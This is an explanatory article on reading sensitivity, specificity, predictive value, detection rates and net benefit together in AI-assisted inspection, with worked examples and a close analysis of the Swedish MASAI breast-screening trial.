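# Reading sensitivity and defect-detection rates together in AI-assisted inspection

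## The measures and how they combine

In AI-assisted inspection, a machine-learning system helps a person look for something that most items do not have, such as a crack in a rail, a tumour on a mammogram or a gun in a suitcase. The system scores each image or signal, then either marks the items that score high enough or shows the person the score. Evaluators usually report sensitivity, specificity, a detection rate and some count of false alarms. None of these measures is enough on its own to determine whether the inspection got better, because each leaves out information needed to make a decision.

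The arithmetic that connects the measures comes from signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1950s for electronic signals and psychologists then applied to human observers. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, applied it to detecting cancers, cracks in aircraft wings and explosives in luggage, because each requires a yes-or-no decision on evidence that is usually ambiguous. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, note that the theory applies to decisions made by a human, a machine, or the two working together.

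AI can enter the work at several points. It may show its marks on the screen while the person looks. As a *second reader*, it shows its verdict only after the person has judged, usually when the two disagree. In *triage*, it decides which items get more human attention and which get less. The same measures apply in all three cases.

### Four outcomes

A *defect* is whatever the inspection looks for, such as a crack, a cancer or a weapon. An item either has a defect or does not, and the inspection either flags it or passes it, so there are four possible outcomes. A *hit* is an item with a defect that the inspection flags, and a *miss* is one that it passes. A *false alarm* (engineers often say "false call") is a sound item that the inspection flags, and a *correct pass* is one that it passes.

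Take 100,000 items, of which 0.5% are defective. An AI and a person each inspect all of them, separately.

| | 500 defective items | 99,500 sound items |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags | 450 hits | 4,975 false alarms |
| AI passes | 50 misses | 94,525 correct passes |
| Person flags | 400 hits | 2,985 false alarms |
| Person passes | 100 misses | 96,515 correct passes |

*Prevalence*, or the base rate, is the share of inspected items that have the defect, here 0.5%. *Sensitivity* is the share of defective items that the inspection finds, which is 90% (450 of 500) for the AI and 80% for the person. *Specificity* is the share of sound items that it passes, which is 95% for the AI and 97% for the person. Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated within a column of the table, so neither depends on prevalence. The *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of flagged items that have the defect,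 is calculated within a row and depends heavily on prevalence.

Filling in such a table requires a *reference standard*, meaning later or better evidence about whether the defect was really there. Swets and colleagues rate medicine's standard, the analysis of tissue after surgery or autopsy, as quite good, but note that it is available mostly for positive cases. For negative cases, doctors rely on years of follow-up without symptoms. The problem is worse in metal testing, because confirming which specimens have cracks requires cutting up the whole set, which then can't be used to test the next technique. If the result of the test under evaluation helps decide which items count as defective, its measured accuracy comes out too high, because the test is being compared partly with itself.

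### What moves a detection rate

Sensitivity is hard to measure outside a laboratory because it requires a count of the misses, and the misses are the defects nobody noticed. Many programmes therefore report a *detection rate*: defects found per item, per person or per mile inspected. This needs no knowledge of the misses at all. It is also a product of two things:

*detection rate = prevalence × sensitivity*

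For the AI above, 0.5% × 90% gives 0.45%, or 4.5 defects per 1,000 items. The person's rate is 4 per 1,000.

A change in the detection rate could come from a change in sensitivity, prevalence, or both. Suppose a site reports 4 per 1,000 one year, brings in an AI, and reports 4.5 per 1,000 the next. Sensitivity may have risen from 80% to 90% while prevalence stayed at 0.5%. But the rate would be the same if sensitivity had stayed at 80% and prevalence had risen to 0.5625%, or if sensitivity had fallen to 75% and prevalence had risen to 0.6%.

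The usual solution is to randomly assign items from the same population to two groups and compare the groups over the same period. Prevalence is then about equal in both groups and cancels when one detection rate is divided by the other. For example, detection rates of 4.5 and 4 give a ratio of 1.125, as do sensitivities of 90% and 80%. This ratio doesn't show how high either sensitivity is, since 45% and 40% would also give 1.125. It is a valid ratio of sensitivities only if both groups count the same things as defects. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) note in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* that finding a low-grade prostate cancer counts as overdiagnosis, because only high-grade cancer benefits from early treatment. A test that found more low-grade cancers would therefore raise the detection rate without helping patients.

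"Detection rate" also has a second meaning, which causes confusion, because many engineers use it for sensitivity. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026), for example, uses it for the probability that a monitor raises an alert given that an attack is under way. One writer can therefore give the AI above a detection rate of 90% and another can give it 0.45%, and both are right, because the first divides by the defects present and the second by the items inspected. Engineers who test metal parts also use *probability of detection* (POD), which is sensitivity as a function of flaw size, so a POD of 90% for a long crack is little guide to the POD for a short one.

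### From sensitivity to predictive value

A person looking at a flagged item wants to know how likely it is that the defect is there. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

*PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]*

The numerator is the share of all items that are hits, and the denominator is the share of all items that get a flag. For the AI, the ratio is 450 / 5,425, or 8.3%. About eleven of every twelve flags are false, even though the AI has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If prevalence rises to 5% and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the ratio becomes 4,500 / 9,250, or 48.6%.

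The same rule is easier to remember in terms of odds. A flag multiplies the odds of a defect by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), called the likelihood ratio. For the AI, this is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. At 0.5% prevalence, the odds before inspection are 1 to 199, and a flag raises them to 18 to 199. At 5% prevalence, a flag raises them from 1 to 19 to 18 to 19. The likelihood ratio is the same in both cases, so the results differ only because the starting odds differ.

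People have long made this mistake. The psychologists Meehl and Rosen (1955) addressed it in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, when clinicians were adopting personality tests in large numbers. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they had noticed that colleagues tended to equate the probability of a sign given a diagnosis with the probability of the diagnosis given the sign, which amounts to reading sensitivity as PPV. In their own paper, they complained that base rates, which clinicians needed to do better, were "virtually never reported". They also held that a test should allow more correct decisions than one could make from the base rates alone, a standard that many tests fail.

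The example falls far short of Meehl and Rosen's standard. Someone who passes all 100,000 items without looking is right 99.5% of the time, while the AI is right 95.0% of the time and the person 96.9%. But this comparison treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which few people would accept when inspecting an aircraft wing. The standard is a good guard against being impressed by a high percentage, but judging the inspection also requires knowing how bad each kind of error is.

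When defects are very rare, a good-looking specification can turn out to be useless. Swets and colleagues cite a detector for plastic explosives that the US Federal Aviation Administration once considered, with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. One estimate was that in ordinary use it would give five million false alarms for every real bomb. Working backwards, that corresponds to about one bomb in 95 million bags. Nor is this a fault of bad detectors only: Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, observe that even very sensitive warning systems with very strict settings often have a low PPV. Officials concerned with cockpit alarms, Swets and colleagues report, wondered whether one true alarm in twenty was enough to keep pilots responding quickly. (Rarity also affects how well people search in the first place, which Bayes' rule ignores.)

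### Two inspectors, one item

Suppose now that somebody puts the AI's verdicts and the person's side by side. Assume, for the moment, that their errors are independent: knowing that the AI missed a particular defect tells you nothing about whether the person will miss it, and likewise for false alarms. Then the probabilities multiply. Both flag a defective item with probability 0.90 × 0.80 = 72%, and both flag a sound one with probability 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.15%. The four possible pairs of verdicts sort the items like this:

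| Verdicts | Defective | Sound | Probability of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 360 | 149 | 70.7% |
| Only the AI flags | 90 | 4,826 | 1.8% |
| Only the person flags | 40 | 2,836 | 1.4% |
| Neither flags | 10 | 91,689 | 0.01% |

If the site acts only when both the person and the AI flag an item, it finds 360 defects with about 149 false alarms. If it acts when either flags an item, it finds 490 with about 7,811. The first rule reduces false alarms but finds fewer defects than the person does alone, while the second finds more defects but produces more false alarms than the AI does alone.

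The two rules also require different amounts of labour. Under "both must flag", a person needs to inspect only the 5,425 items that the AI flagged, because the rest will pass whatever the person thinks. Under "either may flag", a person needs to inspect the 94,575 items that the AI passed.

Aljumaily and colleagues applied both rules in sequence in a simulation of cyber-defence. Three monitors watched for attacks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and an alert from any one was enough. Sensitivity rose from 61.6% with one monitor to 95.2% with three, and to 98.4% when the simulation added a moderate AI boost to each. The chance of a false alarm on a harmless event also rose, to 14.3%. A human analyst with 90% sensitivity then reviewed the alerts, and a reviewed alert counted only if the analyst agreed. When the analyst reviewed every alert, false alarms fell to 0.7% and sensitivity to 88.5%.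 The paper presents this drop in sensitivity as evidence that full human review is not the best policy for detection. However, the drop follows directly from multiplying 98.4% by 90%, and the model treats every alert that skips review as an attack successfully dealt with. The simulation illustrates the "both" rule well, but it is weak evidence about real analysts.

PPV can also be low when two tests agree. Swets and colleagues quote a 1991 estimate that, in a company workforce where about 0.3% of people carried HIV, someone who tested positive on both a screening test and a confirmatory test had only a 13% probability of being infected. The two positives together raised the odds of infection about 50-fold. The AI and the person in the example, if independent, raise the odds 480-fold, which is why their joint flag looks much more convincing.

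### Why shared errors spoil the sums

The figure of 480 depends on the person and the machine missing defects independently, which seldom happens in practice because the features that make a defect hard for a person to see often make it hard for a machine to detect.

Suppose instead that half of the 500 defects in the example are easy and neither inspector ever misses one. On the hard half, the AI finds 80% and the person finds 60%. Their overall sensitivities are still 90% and 80%, and their errors on any given hard defect are still independent. But both now miss 250 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 20 defects, double the 10 in the table, so the "either may flag" rule finds 480 defects instead of 490.

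False alarms can do more damage. Suppose they all come from one tenth of the sound items, such as those with scratches or awkward welds. Within that group the AI flags half and the person flags 30%, so their overall specificities are again unchanged. The "both must flag" rule now gives 1,493 false alarms instead of the 149 expected from the simple calculation. It finds 370 defects rather than 360, but its PPV drops from 71% to 20%.

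In the extreme case, the AI flags every item the person flags, whether defective or sound. "Either may flag" then gives exactly the AI's results and "both must flag" gives exactly the person's, so the second inspector adds nothing.

None of this shows up in the two inspectors' separate sensitivities and specificities, which are identical in all three versions. To learn how a pair performs, an evaluator has to give both inspectors the same items and count the joint outcomes. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in their own model, where an attacker who gets past one monitor may be well placed to get past the next.

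Independence can also fail when a person sees the AI's verdict before judging, because they may rely on it. Psychologists call it *automation bias* when someone follows a machine's advice, or its lack of an alert, although their own evidence should have prevailed. People can also rely on the AI too little. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) cites earlier research suggesting that operators shift towards an aid's verdict, but by less than would be best. In either case, a person's sensitivity measured without the AI may differ from their sensitivity when using it.

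### Thresholds, the ROC curve and d′

The AI's 90% and 95%, treated as fixed so far, depend in practice on somebody's choice of *threshold*, the strength of evidence at which a person or a system flags an item. The AI gives each item a score. Defective items tend to score higher than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap. A lower threshold therefore finds more defects but raises more false alarms, and a higher one does the reverse.

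Swets and colleagues give an example from mammography. A radiologist who acts when the probability of cancer reaches 5% might catch 80% of cancers and wrongly flag 20% of healthy women. One who acts at 2% might catch 95% and wrongly flag 50%. The higher detection rate alone does not show whether the second radiologist is better than the first or equally good with a lower threshold.

The *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the inspector along one curve. The inspector can reach a higher curve only with better evidence or better use of it. A common summary is the area under the curve, which is the probability that an observer shown one defective item and one sound item would correctly pick the defective one. An area of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0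 is perfect.

*Discriminability*, written d′ ("d-prime"), summarises the same thing from a single point on the curve, at the price of an assumption. Suppose the scores of sound and defective items form two bell curves of equal width. Then d′ is the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations, and it equals z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The two mammography settings come out at 1.68 and 1.64, so they are practically the same radiologist at two thresholds. (Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", which is unfortunate, since it is a different quantity from the share of defects found.)

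For the AI in the example, d′ is 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.93. For the person it is about 2.72. The AI separates defective from sound items somewhat better, but it also has a more lenient threshold. If the person loosened their threshold enough to give false alarms on 5% of sound items, as the AI does, their sensitivity would rise from 80% to about 86%. So about six points of the AI's ten-point lead in sensitivity come from the threshold. If a comparison reports only sensitivity, all ten points appear to come from the AI being better at telling defective items from sound ones.

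Human thresholds vary a great deal. In the 1970s, in a study known as "Have Cracks, Will Travel", the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases. There, 121 technicians inspected them by ultrasound and 133 by eddy current, a method that uses induced electric currents. As Swets and colleagues describe the data, the technicians' false-alarm rates ran from zero to almost 100%. Discriminability also varied, with average areas under the curve ranging from about 0.95 at the best bases to 0.55 at the worst, which is barely better than guessing. Technicians at the same base tended to perform similarly. An average sensitivity would have described hardly anyone in the study, and a claim that an AI beats the human average has the same weakness wherever people differ this much.

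### Where to set the threshold

Which threshold is right depends on what the errors cost. Let *p* be the probability that an item is defective. Flagging it risks a false alarm, with expected cost (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm). Passing it risks a miss, with expected cost *p* × C(miss). Flagging is the cheaper choice when

*p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]*

*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same rule for medical treatment, replacing the harm of a false alarm with the loss from treating a healthy person, and the harm of a miss with the gain from treating a sick one. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/11, or about 9.1%. If it is 200 times as bad, the cut-off is 1/201, or about 0.5%.

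Go back to the four pairs of verdicts. At a cut-off of 9.1%, only the items that both inspectors flagged are worth acting on, since their probability of a defect is 70.7% and the next group's is 1.8%. At 0.5%, the items with a single flag qualify as well. The total costs, counted in false alarms, agree:

| Arrangement | Found | Missed | False alarms | PPV | Cost if a miss = 10 | Cost if a miss = 200 |
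|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 400 | 100 | 2,985 | 11.8% | 3,985 | 22,985 |
| AI alone | 450 | 50 | 4,975 | 8.3% | 5,475 | 14,975 |
| Both must flag | 360 | 140 | 149 | 70.7% | 1,549 | 28,149 |
| Either may flag | 490 | 10 | 7,811 | 5.9% | 7,911 | 9,811 |
| Pass everything | 0 | 500 | 0 | – | 5,000 | 100,000 |

When a miss costs as much as 10 false alarms, "both must flag" is the cheapest arrangement, although it finds the fewest defects of any real inspection in the table. When a miss costs as much as 200, it is the most expensive of the four and "either may flag" is the cheapest. At a ratio of 10, using the AI alone is worse than not inspecting at all, because its PPV of 8.3% is below the 9.1% cut-off and acting on its flags costs more on average than it saves. These totals exclude the inspectors' time, which would add to the cost of any arrangement that has a person look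 at everything.

When errors are shared as in the earlier example, on the hard half of the defects and the troublesome tenth of the sound items, the cost of "both must flag" at a ratio of 10 rises from 1,549 to 2,793. This rule still has the lowest cost, but its advantage over the person alone is half as large as before.

Prevalence matters to the threshold as much as cost does. Swets and colleagues express the best threshold as the likelihood ratio that the evidence must reach, which is the odds against a defect multiplied by the ratio of the costs (they also count the benefits of correct decisions). They then discuss early HIV blood tests, whose manufacturers set the thresholds for screening donated blood. The thresholds did not change when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. Estimated infection rates ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among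 visitors to methadone clinics. With costs held equal, the required likelihood ratio should have fallen from about 3,000 to nearly 1. An AI vendor makes the same mistake by shipping one threshold to every customer, whatever their defect rates.

The example's AI has a poorly set threshold for a cost ratio of 10. On the bell-curve assumption, the best threshold is much stricter. With that threshold and no other change, the AI would find about 335 defects and raise about 640 false alarms, and the cost would fall from 5,475 to about 2,290.

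In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) modelled an automatic alarm, of the kind found in cockpits and power-plant control rooms, and its human operator as two noisy channels with partly correlated errors. They found that the usual practice of setting the alarm to optimise its own detections and false alarms does not give the best performance for the pair. They also found that the pair's results depend heavily on how the operator responds to the alarm.

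The worked example supports them, even though it assumes that the AI's and the person's errors are independent and that the person's behaviour never changes. The strict AI has a cost of 2,290 when used alone. If the person must also agree before anyone acts, the pair finds only about 268 defects and the cost rises slightly, to about 2,340. The AI has already removed most of the false alarms, so the person mainly rejects a fifth of the hits. When a person checks every flag, the best AI threshold can be one that produces many false alarms when the AI is tested alone. For this pair, it is even more lenient than the original, with about 94% sensitivity and 91% specificity, and the cost falls to about 1,490.

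### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, put the cost rule into a single number that one can compute from ordinary test results. They started from the probability of disease at which a patient would opt for treatment, and took it as a measure of how that patient weighs a false positive against a miss. In the explanation that Vickers and colleagues later gave, a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer has a threshold probability of 10%. The odds are 1 to 9, so this doctor is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. The formula is

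*net benefit = (prevalence × sensitivity) − w × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)*

with *w* standing for C(false alarm) / C(miss), which is 1/9 for this doctor. The first term is the detection rate. The second is the number of false alarms per item inspected, converted into defects at an agreed exchange rate. Vickers and colleagues compare it to net profit for a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars.

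Their illustration is a hypothetical test for high-grade prostate cancer with 40% sensitivity and 90% specificity, among men of whom 10% have the disease. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03, equivalent to finding three cancers per hundred men with no unnecessary biopsies. Giving every man a biopsy and giving none both have a net benefit of zero at that threshold. The test is therefore better than either, which its sensitivity alone would not show, since it misses six cancers in ten.

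In the 100,000-item example, with a miss worth 10 false alarms, "both must flag" has a net benefit equivalent to finding 345 defects with no false alarms. The person alone scores about 100 and the AI alone about −48. With a miss worth 200 false alarms, "either may flag" scores highest at 451, followed by the AI alone at 425. The ranking must match the one in the cost table because net benefit is the saving compared with passing every item, measured in defects.

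Net benefit depends on a chosen exchange rate, and reasonable people will differ on it, so the method plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* used thresholds from 5% to 20%, which are higher than the usual rate of bleeding but lower than the point at which doing nothing would be unreasonable. Net benefit also requires predicted probabilities that match the actual risks. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction of a cancer model by ten. The order of the patients and the area under the ROC curve would stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and would not get a biopsy.

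In the example, the best rule changes several times as the cut-off falls. Above 70.7%, where a miss is less than about 0.4 times as bad as a false alarm, it is best to pass every item, even those that both the person and the AI flag. From there down to 1.8%, where a miss is about 54 times as bad as a false alarm, "both must flag" has the highest net benefit. When a miss is between 54 and 71 times as bad, it is best to follow the AI and ignore the person. Above 71 times, "either may flag" is best until a miss is some 9,200 times as bad as a false alarm. Beyond that, it is better to flag all 100,000 items and skip the inspection.

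## Breast screening in Sweden: the MASAI trial

Screening programmes use mammography, an X-ray of the breast, to look for cancer in women who have no symptoms. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, because the second finds some cancers that the first missed. This is a lot of work when more than 99% of the women have no cancer, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Investigators in southwest Sweden ran the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening, to find out whether an AI could pick out the mammograms that need a second radiologist. They also followed the women for two years to count the cancers that screening had not found, a count that most evaluations lack.

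### Sorting mammograms by risk

Between April 2021 and December 2022, software randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups just after their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, and the second could see the first's opinion. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.

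The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists read each mammogram once before turning the marks on. They had instructions to recall any woman whose score was in the top 1%, except for obvious false alarms. A recall, which means asking a woman back for more tests, is the "flag" in this trial. The AI was therefore used both for triage and to help the radiologists read the mammograms, and the trial can't separate the effects of these two uses.

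Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported on the first 80,000 women. They found enormous differences in how often radiologists detected cancer at each level of risk:

| AI score | Mammograms | Cancers found | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

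The investigators showed radiologists the scores to influence their decisions. The best threshold for recall depends on the prevalence of cancer, so a radiologist should need stronger evidence to recall a woman with a low score than one with a score of 10.

Lång and colleagues thought that the scores and marks had not introduced harmful automation bias, because the false-alarm rate was the same in both groups. This is weak reassurance, because a radiologist who trusts a low score too much will miss cancers without raising the false-alarm rate. The overall rate could also stay the same if radiologists raised fewer false alarms at low scores and more at high ones. Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, that the team is now running the same AI on the control group's mammograms, so it can compare the radiologists' errors at each level of risk.

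### More cancers for few extra false alarms

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, gave the screening results for the whole trial, after excluding 19 women:

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
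| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a ratio of 1.29. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.09 to 1.51. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. Nobody measured the time saved, but at 50 an hour, the 48,444 readings avoided would have taken about 970 hours.

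Dividing cancers by recalls gives a PPV of 30.5% with AI and 25.5% without. The AI group had 2.3 false alarms for every cancer found, and the control group had 2.9. The AI group had 83 more recalls, made up of 76 more cancers and 7 more false alarms, or about one extra false alarm for every eleven extra cancers. The true number of extra false alarms could be higher, because the confidence interval for the ratio of false-alarm rates runs from 0.91 to 1.11. At the top of that range, the AI group would have had about 84 extra false alarms, or 1.1 per extra cancer, which is still well below the control group's 2.9 per cancer.

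The radiologists deserve much of the credit for this. Among the first 80,000 women, the AI put 490 mammograms in its highest-risk category, and the radiologists recalled only 189 of those women despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them. Of the women recalled, 136 had cancer, a PPV of 72%. If the radiologists had recalled all 490 and found no more cancers, the PPV in this category would have been 28%.

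The AI group had so few extra false alarms that its net benefit is higher than the control group's at any plausible exchange rate between false alarms and missed cancers. But the net-benefit formula counts every extra cancer as worth finding.

### Counting the misses

Screening researchers estimate misses by counting *interval cancers*. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93 women.

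Sensitivity then follows from adding the interval cancers to the cancers found at screening:

*AI group: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%*

*Control group: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%*

Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031) and looks like good evidence that radiologists with AI miss fewer cancers. However, in a randomised trial, the ratio of detection rates between the groups should be about the same as the ratio of sensitivities, but here the ratios are 1.29 and 1.09.

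The two ratios differ because the AI group had 420 known cancers and the control group had 355. Per 1,000 women, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers than screening without it, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. The AI group therefore had 1.2 more known cancers per 1,000 women, or about 64 more in total after adjusting for the slightly different group sizes.

Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from these extra detections. Suppose that the AI group had found its 338 cancers but had interval cancers at the same rate as the control group. Its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so 4.6 of the 6.7 points would remain without the prevention of a single interval cancer. If only the interval cancers had changed, sensitivity would have been 76.2%, a gain of 2.4 points. (The two parts overlap slightly, so they add up to more than 6.7.)

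The number of interval cancers is an imperfect measure of how many cancers radiologists miss. Some interval cancers were invisible or absent when the woman had her mammogram. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, had two radiologists look back at the mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and sort them into true negatives, false negatives and those with minimal signs. They cite studies in which about 20–30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. Some missed cancers also never become interval cancers. If a radiologist overlooks a slow-growing tumour, it may cause no symptoms before the next screening round, when another radiologist finds it and it counts as a success.

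Measured sensitivity therefore depends on how long investigators wait and which later cancers they count. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an evaluation of a Google system on 115,973 mammograms from England's National Health Service (NHS), used 39 months of follow-up. The first radiologist to read each mammogram had a sensitivity of 43.7%, against 54.1% for the AI. Their detection rates were 7.54 and 9.33 per 1,000, so both sensitivities imply a total of about 17 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.7 in MASAI's control group. The radiologists' low sensitivity doesn't show that they are worse than Swedish ones, because it is for one reader rather than two, the women differed, and the long wait added many cancers to the denominator. The AI and the radiologist judged the same mammograms, so the denominator was the same for both,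 and the AI's detection rate and sensitivity were each 1.24 times the radiologist's.

### Why the "12% reduction" is not a finding

Lund University announced the result under the heading "Fewer missed cancer cases" and said there were 12% fewer interval cancers with AI. Allegretto also reported that AI reduces interval cancers by 12%, and Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wrote of "significant decreases". The rates were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The difference amounts to eleven women out of more than 100,000. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with AI reducing interval cancers by about a third or increasing them by nearly a fifth. The p-value was 0.41, meaning that if AI had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise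 by chance about two times in five.

The trial showed *non-inferiority*, meaning that the AI group's interval cancer rate was not worse than the control group's by more than a margin chosen in advance. The investigators set the margin at 20% because they thought interval cancers should be weighed against radiologists' work. The whole confidence interval therefore had to lie below 1.20, and its upper end was 1.18. Their secondary hypothesis, that AI was better, required the whole interval to lie below 1.00, so the trial did not confirm it.

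Non-inferiority is a useful result for a programme that wants to save nearly half its readings, because it mainly needs to know that it won't miss many more cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. Because that range includes an increase, a health service could not reasonably promise women fewer interval cancers, but it could reasonably accept the risk in exchange for the saved work and the higher detection rate.

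If the true rates were those observed in MASAI, a trial would need about 1.1 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a 12% reduction with a statistically significant result. A much bigger reduction would be easier to confirm, but may be impossible with mammography alone. If only 20–30% of interval cancers were clearly visible beforehand, then finding all of those and no others would reduce the rate by 20–30%. Better software may do little to change this. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

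### Which cancers were extra

Gommers and colleagues base much of their argument on the types of interval cancer. The AI group had fewer that were invasive, meaning they had grown into surrounding tissue (75 against 89). It also had fewer over 20 mm across (38 against 48) and fewer that were "non-luminal A" (43 against 59), a label for every invasive subtype except luminal A, which has the best outlook. If AI mainly prevents the dangerous interval cancers, it could help women even though the total hardly changes.

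These three comparisons overlap, because a single tumour that is large and aggressive can count in all of them. Gommers and colleagues present them as descriptive and do not claim statistical significance. Even for non-luminal A cancers, where the difference is greatest, a rough confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.49 to 1.08, which includes 1.

The case becomes more interesting when one adds the cancers found at screening, from Hernström and colleagues. In each cell below, the AI group comes first:

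| Type of cancer | Found at screening | Interval | All known | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive, non-luminal A | 98 / 77 | 43 / 59 | 141 / 136 | 69.5% / 56.6% |
| Other invasive | 172 / 140 | 32 / 30 | 204 / 170 | 84.3% / 82.4% |
| In situ | 68 / 45 | 7 / 4 | 75 / 49 | 90.7% / 91.8% |

The two groups had nearly the same total number of aggressive cancers (first row), as expected after randomisation. In the AI group, 21 more of them were found at screening and 16 fewer afterwards. Earlier detection would produce this pattern, and it's the best evidence in the trial that AI helped radiologists find cancers that matter. However, the comparison was made after the fact and the numbers are modest.

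The other two rows contain 60 of the 65 additional cancers. In situ cancers, which have not grown into surrounding tissue, are the clearest example of how sensitivity can mislead. Radiologists found 51% more of them in the AI group, yet sensitivity was about one percentage point lower in that group. In situ cancers seldom cause symptoms, so those that radiologists miss rarely turn up as interval cancers. This is largely why sensitivity for this type is above 90% in both groups.

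There are three possible explanations for the extra cancers, and they may all be partly true.

Chance may explain some of the surplus in cancers detected with AI, because the AI group may have included more women with cancer. The ratio of all known cancers between the groups is 1.18, with a rough confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.36, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole surplus but could easily explain some of it. The AI group's lead in detection also grew late in the trial. Among the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues counted 244 detected cancers in the AI group and 203 in the control group, a ratio of 1.20. Subtracting these from the final totals leaves about 94 and 59 for the remaining 26,000 women, a ratio of nearly 1.6. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to use the AI and trusting it more. That may be right, but chance could also produce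 a difference of this size between the two periods.

Another is that AI led to earlier diagnosis of cancers that would have surfaced after the follow-up ended. In that case the control group has a similar number of cancers that nobody has found yet, and its true sensitivity is lower than 73.8%. Adding 64 undiscovered cancers to its misses would bring it down to 62.6%, so the advantage of AI would be about 18 points instead of 6.7. (Some of the AI group's own misses would surface later too, which would lower both figures.)

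The last is *overdiagnosis*, the detection of a cancer that would never have made the woman ill in her lifetime. Treating it can only harm her. If all 64 were overdiagnosed, they should be excluded from the AI group's results, and its sensitivity would then be 77.0%, only 3.2 points above the control group's. Counting these women as false alarms would lower its PPV from 30.5% to 24.7%, slightly below the control group's. The usual PPV counts overdiagnosed cancers as correct detections, because a biopsy confirms that they are cancers.

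Overdiagnosis was a worry after the first 80,000 women, when the AI group had 60 in situ cancers and the control group had 38. Hernström and colleagues found the full results more reassuring. Low-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase (3 in each group). Of the 21 extra cancers in the main in situ category, 12 were high-grade and therefore likely to become invasive. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel took this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

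Finding more small tumours that have not spread could mean that screening is catching dangerous cancers early, but it could also reflect overdiagnosis. Among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in grade I, the slowest-growing (100 with AI, 67 without). AI did not find more low-grade in situ cancers, which is evidence against the worst possibility, that it mostly finds harmless lesions. But this doesn't show how many of the grade I and luminal A cancers would ever have caused harm.

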